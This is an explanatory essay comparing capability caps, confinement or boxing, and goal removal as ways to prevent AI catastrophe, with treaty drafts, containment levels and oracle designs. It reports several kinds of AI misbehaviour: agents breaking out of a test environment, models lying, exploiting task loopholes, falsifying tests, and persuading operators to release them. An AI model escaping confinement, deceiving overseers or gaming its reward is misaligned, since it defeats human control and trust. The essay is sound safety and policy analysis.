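# Capability limits, affordance restriction and goal removal compared as strategies against AI catastrophe

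## The three factors and the three strategies

Capability limits, affordance restriction and goal removal are three strategies for preventing artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe, above all one in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. A capability limit is any rule that stops AI systems from exceeding a set level of ability, such as a pause on building stronger systems. Affordance restriction limits what a system can do in the world without reducing its ability, for instance by denying it internet access or money. Its strictest form is confinement, also called boxing, in which the system runs on a sealed computer and can do little except exchange text with its operators. Goal removal means designing and training a system to predict or explain without pursuing outcomes.

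*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances (the means to act) and goal-directedness to escape human control with catastrophic results. The paper calls these the three "pillars of agency". If it is right, removing any one of them should prevent most such disasters, and each of the three strategies removes a different one.

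### What the factors mean

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and solve problems. "Capability" is that ability as measured on tasks. Bengio's group counts planning as a special kind of reasoning, a search for the sequence of actions most likely to succeed. Intelligence varies in breadth as well as depth, so a system may excel at one kind of task but fail at others.

Affordances are the actions open to a system through its output channels, tools, permissions, money, accounts and physical controls. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range: a weighing scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Even a system on a sealed computer has some affordances, because operators read its output and may act on it.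 Bengio and colleagues point out that limiting a system to the internet is not much of a restriction, because human hackers do a great deal of damage from a keyboard and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

Goal-directedness is harder to define. It means selecting outputs because they bring about some states of the world rather than others. Bengio's group defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine fits this definition because it prefers winning to losing.

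The same paper uses a classifier to illustrate the line between having a goal and having none. The classifier reads scans and outputs a probability *q* that the patient has a disease. Standard training gives it a penalty of −log *q* when the disease is present and −log(1 − *q*) when it is absent. If a share *p* of similar scans show the disease, the average penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*, so the classifier does best by reporting the true frequency. The evidence alone determines this output, and the classifier has no goal. If every disease case is counted double, the lowest average penalty moves to *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and the best output for a scan with even odds becomes 67%. The output now also depends on someone's choice about which error matters more, so on this definition the classifier has a preference. That preference is minimal and far from a plan to achieve anything, which shows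 how widely goal-directedness can vary in degree.

Language models are hard to place on this scale. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. Further training with rewards can make it goal-directed, and so can scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it take many steps, use tools and keep notes. Because the model imitates text written by people with goals, a prompt describing a goal tends to produce output that pursues it. A system can therefore become more goal-directed after training, without any change to the model itself.

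Each factor can be low while the other two are high:

- **Low affordances.** A person with locked-in syndrome, the example Bengio's group uses, may be brilliant and full of wishes and still have no way to act on the world. The AI counterpart is a capable planner on a sealed machine whose output nobody reads.
- **Low intelligence.** A self-driving car has a destination to reach and a tonne of metal to reach it with, but it knows only driving.
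- **Low goal-directedness.** A pure text predictor with access to email and a code interpreter knows a great deal and could do a great deal, but it has no reason to use those tools in any particular direction until a prompt supplies one.

### The claim that danger requires all three

A system without enough intelligence cannot find a plan that survives human opposition, and without affordances it cannot carry one out. The role of goals is less obvious, since a system can do harm by mistake. Bengio (2025), in the spring 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, answers that a mistake might kill somebody, whereas getting rid of humanity would take many actions, coordinated over a long period and perhaps across many AI systems. Errors do not produce that kind of coordination by accident, so something has to select the actions for where they lead.

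The 2025 paper concludes that eliminating any one property would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". That does not cover every loss-of-control risk, or other kinds of risk from AI. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, the organisation now building the system that the paper proposed, made the weaker claim, as a "starting point", that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. The weaker claim is sensible because every factor comes in degrees, and real systems will have a little of whatever their designers tried to remove. The argument is straightforward when a factor is entirely absent, but it does not show whether a little of that factor is safe while the other two grow.

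Bengio's group credits the framework to Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark. Krueger (2024) presented one version in an invited talk, "Safe and trustworthy agents: an oxymoron?", at a workshop on trustworthy agents. Tegmark presented another in remarks at a Paris conference in February 2025. The fullest written account of Krueger's version, though at second hand, is *scientist ai*, a set of unsigned notes on Bengio's 2025 talks. Krueger's factors were intelligence, affordances and "self", meaning internal goals and intention, and the claim was that any two together are safe and all three are dangerous. But according to the notes, even a little affordance can make an agentic "oracle", a system that only answers questions, dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that any two are safe.

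Bengio's group also does not rely on the simple rule that one restriction is enough, although its own argument supports that rule. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is designed to have no goals and to do nothing except report estimates of the probability that statements are true. The group uses both restrictions because agency is a matter of degree and a safety design should not depend on a single barrier. It leaves intelligence free to grow because of a forecast about politics. In the talk, Bengio hoped that people would wake up to the risk but thought it very unlikely that anyone would "stop that train" of rising capability. That left intention as the factor through which scientists could change the outcome. Someone more hopeful about treaties could accept the three-factor analysis and still choose to cap capability.

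### Other ways to divide the problem

In the earlier *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted methods for controlling a superintelligent system into only two groups, capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Capability control includes boxing and "stunting", which means limiting the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Motivation selection includes specifying goals directly, having the system work out what people would want, and "domesticity", which means giving it only modest ambitions. Bengio makes much the same split in his talk, where he treats harm as the product of intention and capability.

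In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a different division, reading the letters of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre considers systems that are high in all three the most dangerous and proposes strict liability for their developers, who would answer for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Systems that lack one property would fall under ordinary fault-based rules. Examples are a limited personal assistant, which is weak, a self-driving car, which is narrow, and a highly capable general system that is passive and largely unable to act independently. Hard caps on computing power would back up the liability rules.

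Not all such schemes include goals. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernandez Orallo separate generality, capability and control, where control means a system's power over its environment. They ask, for example, whether a very general system could have little control. Control resembles affordances, but none of the three factors corresponds to goal-directedness.

The differences show when the definitions meet the same proposals:

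| Proposal | Pillars of agency | Capability control or motivation selection | Autonomy, generality, intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that knows only one field | Limits intelligence | Capability control | Lacks generality |
| A general agent on a sealed computer | Limits affordances | Capability control | Lacks autonomy |
| A general agent that can plan only a few steps ahead | Limits intelligence | Capability control | Lacks autonomy |
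| A general predictor without goals | Removes goal-directedness | Motivation selection, loosely | Lacks autonomy |
| A general agent with good goals | Removes nothing | Motivation selection | Lacks nothing |

The sealed agent and the goalless predictor are the most important case. They look alike under Aguirre's liability rules because both are passive, but they would behave very differently if someone connected them to the internet, because only the agent would have goals to pursue there. Bostrom's division separates them, but it groups sealing a system with stunting it, even though an inspector would check the first by looking at cables and permissions and the second by measuring ability. A pause has no natural place in Bostrom's scheme, which is about controlling a superintelligence that somebody has built.

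Researchers also classify short-range planning differently. Bengio and colleagues treat planning as reasoning, so limiting it limits intelligence. Aguirre lists planning among the ingredients of autonomy and suggests keeping autonomy low by building "myopic" systems with hobbled planning.

Only the pillars of agency scheme separates all three strategies, so it is the most useful one for comparing them. But its single scale of "intelligence" blurs a distinction that Aguirre draws well, between limiting how well a system performs and limiting which fields it works in. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can far outperform people in one field without being general.

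### Goal removal is not alignment

Alignment means giving an AI system good goals, or at least the goals its developers intended, while goal removal means giving it none. People easily confuse the two because both deal with motives, and Bostrom's division puts them under one heading. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the standard argument for extinction risk in steps. That argument assumes both that superhuman systems will be goal-directed and that most of their goals will be bad. Goal removal is meant to prevent the first condition, while alignment allows for goal-directed systems but tries to make their goals good.

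Alignment can fail because people stated the goal loosely, or because the system learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but differed from it in use. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every possible case, which is much of why they want a system that doesn't need such a statement. Goal removal fails when the system acquires goals anyway, through training or scaffolding. A goalless predictor also can't carry out a task by itself, as an aligned agent could. The two approaches can be used together, for example with a goalless system as a guardrail that estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

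### Kinds of harm, and how to compare the strategies

Loss of control is one of several dangers. Misuse is harm that a human user intends, such as using an AI system to design a biological weapon. Misalignment is harm from a system that acts against its developers' intent. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes institutions and competition, without any single bad actor. Aguirre describes a case in which AI systems run by a handful of giant companies absorb so much of economic and social life that most people lose their power over it. Nobody has to intend that result, and the systems could be doing exactly what their owners ask. The International AI Safety Report, whose production Bengio led, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, though "malfunction" is broader than misalignment and includes ordinary errors.

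Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Bengio's group worries about people who would deliberately release an AI system with a drive to preserve itself, some of them because they would welcome the replacement of humanity. The claim about the three factors still applies, since the released system would need all three to succeed. But a developer who leaves goals out of its own system does not stop someone else from putting them into another.

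The strategies can be compared on five tests. The first is sufficiency, or whether holding one factor down keeps the danger low while the others rise. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The second test is verifiability, or what an outsider could check. Regulators can count the computing power used to train a model, but Aguirre calls that count a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. No comparable measure exists for goals.

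The first factor is how much usefulness people give up under a strategy. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later without AGI and calls this "a real cost". The second is robustness to competition, meaning whether a restriction survives when rivals gain by dropping it. Bengio's group thinks that competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous systems. The third is coverage, meaning which of misuse, misalignment and structural risk a strategy reduces. A strategy can work well against one of these risks and poorly against another. Aguirre's proposal allows for this by calling for stricter regulation of an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive, because a person could use its answers to cause harm.

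## The case for capping or pausing capability

The case for a capability limit begins with the claim that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give their reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. An automated training process sets these weights, and nobody can adjust them directly to give the system a chosen goal. Easier problems also remain unsolved. Users still find prompts that make models produce what their developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The group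 expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

Supporters say that if nobody can make such a system safe, the reliable course is to build only weaker ones, which cannot cause the catastrophe. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That makes the claim about weaker systems true by definition, but leaves the practical problem of finding where the dangerous level lies. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, which is a reason to brake early.

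A cap also doesn't depend on a theory of goals, because a limit on the computing power used in training works the same way whether a system has good goals, bad goals or none.

Supporters of a pause don't need to think that disaster is likely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show that a pause would reduce it, because that depends on what people do with the time.

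Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to halt capability advances, possibly for decades, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. Some AI companies hope to shorten that time by having early human-level systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it.

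### Forms a cap can take

The most common proposal is to cap training compute, measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can, however, estimate the number of operations in advance.

A tested capability threshold measures ability more directly. Regulators would prohibit any system that could, for example, copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work or carry out cyberattacks at a set level of skill. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks such a rule might never need loosening, because it would be tied to the danger itself. But nobody has yet defined levels that would withstand deliberate gaming, and governments would disagree about which useful abilities to give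 up. The test can also come too late, because developers must build a system before anyone can test it.

A freeze at the current frontier is easier to explain. It could hold each company at its present level, which would preserve the leader's advantage, or let the others catch up to the leader first. Both versions make sense only if it is safe to stay at the current frontier. A ban on certain research could accompany any of these limits, because better training methods raise capability even when the amount of computing stays the same.

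The remaining option is to set the limit by "breakout time", a term from nuclear arms control for how long a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. AI regulators would estimate how long they would need to detect and stop a violator, and set the limit far enough below the dangerous level to give them that time. The limit could therefore rule out some systems that are harmless in themselves.

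Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. AI models help researchers build stronger ones, so the last stage may go fastest. Some supporters of a pause therefore propose a target of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure will be at least one. Regulators could meet the target with different combinations of restrictions, for instance by permitting a stronger model but fewer chips. They might also have to order companies to delete their strongest models, but a developer breaking the rules could still start from the best open-weights model, since anyone may have a copy. The main weakness of the approach is that it relies on forecasting breakout time, and AI forecasts have wide margins of error.

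### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft combines a compute ceiling with a research ban. Its rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the coalition makes an exception |
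| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is deliberately below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Many of their weights are public and nobody can recall them, but large modifications can still be prevented, which is why there is a separate limit on further training. The coalition could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

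To stop people from training large models in secret, the draft limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to place every larger cluster in declared facilities, where inspectors could check its use. Private companies could still own the chips.

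The research restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher's group admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a compute ceiling would not limit ability for long without it, because the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. One precedent is United States law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. But the group describes checking compliance with the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

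The United States and China would form the agreement's executive council, and others could join later. This is because the group estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run in the monitored range. An alternative draft on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on extinction risk from AI, has the same FLOP limits but would have an international agency approve the runs. Under that draft, a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

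Enforcement would start with sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members could take these steps only as a last resort, would have to explain them publicly and could not use them to seize territory or change a government. Members could also take them against countries outside the agreement. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

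Enforcement looks weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A special inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on the threat of force against a nuclear power. Scher thinks the technology itself offers some protection, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. But that deters only governments that share MIRI's view of alignment, since a government that expected its own system to obey would still have a reason to cheat.

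In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement they proposed would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, regulators would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. By late 2026 AI models were substantially speeding up work on their successors, so an agreement signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls.

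### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would instead combine a permanent ban based on capability with a temporary pause. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

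Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment. In the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill.

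The first definition sets a much lower bar than MIRI's, since a system can match people at many tasks without being able to defeat them. The bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits, which it treats as steps towards superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, the bill would remove existing products as well as stop new ones. A supporter could answer that if nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, a ban has to take effect before that level. That is a reasonable argument for a margin of safety, but it does not settle how wide the margin should be, and a criminal law needs a clear boundary.

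The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary and supports a federal AI agency, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The Sanders-Casar bill partly addresses the objection to unilateral action. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But it would bind American developers before any such agreement existed, and MIRI's estimate of a six-month gain suggests that this might achieve little alone.

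As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

### Are the thresholds too low?

Critics of MIRI's 16-chip limit have tested it with some arithmetic. Suppose that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at half its potential. Sixteen of them would then need

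5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 1,980 years. Runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, the critics add, so smaller ones should be acceptable. Even if training became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would still need about 50 years, and on this view a limit of 64 would be strict enough.

The calculation is correct, but it measures the time needed to reach the frontier, while MIRI's limit is meant to keep people below 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less. H100s can also run about twice as fast at a lower numerical precision that is suitable for training. At that speed, 16 chips reach the limit in two years and 64 reach it in six months. The allowance for efficiency is also small, since a tenfold gain takes just over two years at the past rate of threefold a year. The critics' figure of 50 years therefore depends on a research ban that works.

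This reply shows that the chip limit fits the ceiling, but not that the ceiling is in the right place. The critics would set the ceiling by what has proved harmless so far. MIRI's group sets it well below that, because later methods could get more out of the same computing power and because setting the ceiling too high is a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The coalition could raise a ceiling that was too low, but nobody could undo the release of a superintelligent system. This difference justifies some caution, but it would justify almost any ceiling, however low, unless someone also counts the lost benefits.

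### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Such an agreement would give governments power to monitor data centres, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and as few as one to ten people might control the system. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports of sensitive technology. They suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards.

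The comparison is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is far off, or that many companies would reach it together, would be accepting new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The reply also deals mainly with governments and their citizens. Among countries, the draft openly concentrates power in the United States and China, which could amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. A larger council would spread this power but make decisions harder to reach, since every member would have a veto.

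### A jump when the cap lifts

Another objection to a cap, known as "overhang", is that capability might jump when the cap ends. While the cap keeps training runs small, factories can keep making chips and companies can keep collecting data. If the cap is then lifted, developers can use the accumulated chips and data all at once. Moving from a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP straight to runs of 5 × 10²⁶ would be a 500-fold increase, and a larger stock of chips would permit an even bigger one. Capability might then rise faster than it would have without a cap, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems.

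One remedy is to lift the cap in a series of gradual increases, as Finke envisages. If regulators tripled the cap each year, the same 500-fold increase would take nearly six years. Restricting more than one input also helps. MIRI's draft bans work on better chips and training methods, and allows but does not require the council to limit annual chip production. But the draft also lets manufacturers keep supplying chips to run existing models, and many of those chips could be used for training after the cap ended.

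Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a short pause that limits only compute and has a fixed end date. Finke points out that developers who expected such a pause to expire could spend its final months preparing for a rush. Regulators might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the rules harder to enforce. The objection is much weaker against a long halt with a gradual exit, provided governments keep enforcing the rules while they loosen them.

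### Deciding when to lift it

Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set out specific criteria for ending it altogether. Most of their exit clauses deal with a country that wants to leave early. For AI, Finke rates seven possible arrangements by how accurately they track the danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how much precedent they have:

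| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
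| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives most weight to accuracy, which favours progress in safety and preparedness. MIRI's group also leans that way, and its suggested conditions include a record of solved alignment problems over several years and an expert consensus that the methods work. Governments can impose a limit without understanding an AI system's goals, but under either approach, to judge whether lifting the limit is safe, they need some way of predicting how stronger systems will behave.

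Tests of existing systems show how hard it is to write such an exit condition. Finke describes work by Zou and colleagues on a system built to resist harmful requests. In 3,000 combined hours of testing, no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Under an exit condition based on the first test, the system would have been judged safe too early.

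Because nobody can yet write good conditions, Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would draft them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two or let it end. Countries have a reason to join because the agreement does not commit them forever, but any member that wants the cap to end also has a reason to reject every proposed condition.

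Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in MIRI's draft. The shorter period matches the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, and is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

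## The case for confining AI systems and restricting their actions

Unlike a cap on capabilities, affordance restriction lets developers keep building more capable systems. Its supporters argue that an AI system can do harm only through some channel, such as text that a person reads, a command that a computer runs, a payment or a motor. People build these channels, so they can inspect, narrow or close them, but nobody knows how to inspect or restrict a model's goals in the same way. They can also set different limits for each use without reducing the model's ability. A hospital might let a model read scans and draft reports without internet access, while a software company gives the same model a code interpreter and a test copy of its database.

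*Containment Verification* (2026) takes this idea furthest. The designer defines the kinds of action that a model can request, such as reading a file. A layer of ordinary software receives each request and either carries it out or refuses it. The designer then uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that this layer never breaks a stated rule, whatever the model requests. The proof therefore holds regardless of the model's capabilities or goals, whereas adversarial testing covers only the cases that somebody tried.

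Such a proof covers the model's requests but not their consequences. If the rule allows emails, the layer will also send a fraudulent one. The proof also assumes that the model has no other route to the outside world. Because it concerns one fixed piece of software, it does not conflict with proofs that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI program is contained.

### Restrictions from strict to loose

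Developers can choose from a wide range of restrictions, here in rough order of strictness:

| Restriction | What the system can do | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| No output | Compute, with no effect on anyone | None, while it lasts |
| Yes-or-no answers | Choose between two words | Judging whether a design has a flaw |
| Answers from a fixed list | Choose one of the listed items | Picking the most promising research project |
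| Free text | Write anything to a reader | Explaining, advising and drafting |
| Approved tools | Use the tools that developers have listed | Searching a database |
| Revocable permissions | Use accounts or money until someone withdraws access | Booking travel within a budget |
| Short planning horizon | Act widely, but plan only a few steps ahead | Long tasks that a person reviews step by step |
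| One domain | Plan and act freely within one field | Driving a car |

Revocable permissions let a company start with tight limits and loosen them with experience. They work best against harm that builds up slowly, such as a series of bad purchases. They do little against a single irreversible act, because withdrawing access afterwards cannot restore a deleted archive or make a published secret private again.

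A short planning horizon restricts how far ahead a system looks when it chooses an action, without closing any channel. *MONA* (2025) describes training such a system by rewarding each step for its immediate result and for a supervisor's opinion of whether the step is good. The supervisor supplies the foresight, so the model gains no reward by setting up a trick that would benefit it several steps later. In one of the paper's experiments, a longer horizon led the model to exploit a loophole in its task more often, but it also tended to improve performance. The method cannot prevent a trick that fits inside a single step, so the steps have to be small. For a strongly superhuman system they might have to be very small, and nobody knows how much ability the system would lose as a result.

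Developers can confine a system to one domain by limiting what it knows, what it can do, or both. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a narrow agent, such as a robot for drug discovery, might be safe enough to operate if its actions are also confined to its speciality. But they warn that several narrow agents could collude, so checking each agent separately might miss a danger from the group.

### How much a narrow channel can carry

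Limiting a system to yes-or-no answers is much stricter than allowing free text. With *n* answers, the system can choose among 2ⁿ messages, so twenty answers allow 2²⁰, or about a million. If the system may also decline to answer, each question has three possible results and the total rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from 30 letters and punctuation marks, could be any of 30³⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁴⁴³¹. Nearly all of them are gibberish. Ordinary English carries very roughly one bit of information (one yes-or-no answer) per character, so there are about 2³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰³, plausible pages, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

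A system limited to 20 yes-or-no answers, rather than a page of text, has no room for the argument, offer or threat it would need to talk its way out of confinement. Operators can also prepare for a short message. Five yes-or-no answers have only 32 possible combinations, so people could go through them all beforehand and decide what to do in each case. They could not do this for the roughly one million combinations of 20 answers, let alone the 10⁹⁰³ possible pages.

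However, the protection weakens with repeated use. Twenty answers a day for a year add up to 7,300 bits, more than twice as many as the page of English. The size of a message also doesn't limit the damage it can do. If a government asks whether an experimental virus is safe to release, a false "yes" takes only one bit. The number of bits measures how precisely a system can steer its readers, not the harm, which depends on what they have decided to do with the answer.

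### Confinement as a tool for testing

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, recommend confinement for studying dangerous systems, but not as a permanent solution. They expect the first human-level systems to be unsafe and want developers to find the faults before such a system can reach the internet. A system that had learned what people value and would help its developers correct its mistakes would no longer need confinement.

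Babcock and colleagues distinguish three levels of containment. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes, which keep a program away from the rest of a computer. It suits a group that doesn't yet have a human-level system and would need to contain one only until somebody noticed the breakthrough. Medium containment adds modest costs, for instance by preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment includes only measures that developers have strong theoretical reasons to trust against a superintelligence, such as accepting a few yes-or-no answers and shuffling them securely before anyone reads them, or running the whole system in encrypted form. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers in a race would refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind, but might accept measures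 that keep costs within the same order of magnitude.

Existing tools for confining AI systems were already too unreliable in 2017. Critical security flaws had been found within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues looked at, and they saw no reason to think that any of these products could hold a system smarter than people. In summer 2026, AI agents left a test environment and reached outside systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Babcock and colleagues propose combining several different kinds of barrier, so that a flaw in one is not enough to let the system escape. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is one such barrier, but it does not stop a system from falsifying its test results or tampering with the hardware it runs on.

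Proponents of confinement also want to control what information a system receives. Researchers can decide what it reads, and a system that has read about psychology, negotiation and computer security knows more that could help it escape. But a system needs information about people to learn human values, and it could use the same information to manipulate them. Developers have largely abandoned this safeguard. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that they train the leading models on a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised.

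### Two oracle designs

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. It considered them as a more modest alternative to solving the whole problem of a superintelligent system's goals, which had proved harder than researchers expected. The paper reviewed several methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow approach. Even perfect confinement lets an oracle's answers out, and later work tries to deal with that problem.

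In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer, so they propose two designs for oracles that wouldn't give it.

**The counterfactual oracle** earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, they never see the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the event the oracle was asked to predict, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

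Suppose that the question is about a number *F*, such as a company's profit, and that the oracle answers *o*. A suitable reward after an erasure is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises large errors heavily. Let *ε* be the probability of erasure, and let *m* and *v* be the mean and variance of *F* when nobody reads the answer. The oracle's expected reward is then

−*ε* × [*v* + (*m* − *o*)²].

The oracle cannot change *ε*, *v* or *m*, because an unread answer influences nobody. Its best answer is therefore *m*, its honest estimate of what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The oracle would gain no reward by persuading someone to release it, because it gets none when people read its answer.

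Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because publication changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for the unread forecasts but not for the published ones. For a company that would have made 6, it forecast 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, which would be perfectly accurate only because publishing it would raise the profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

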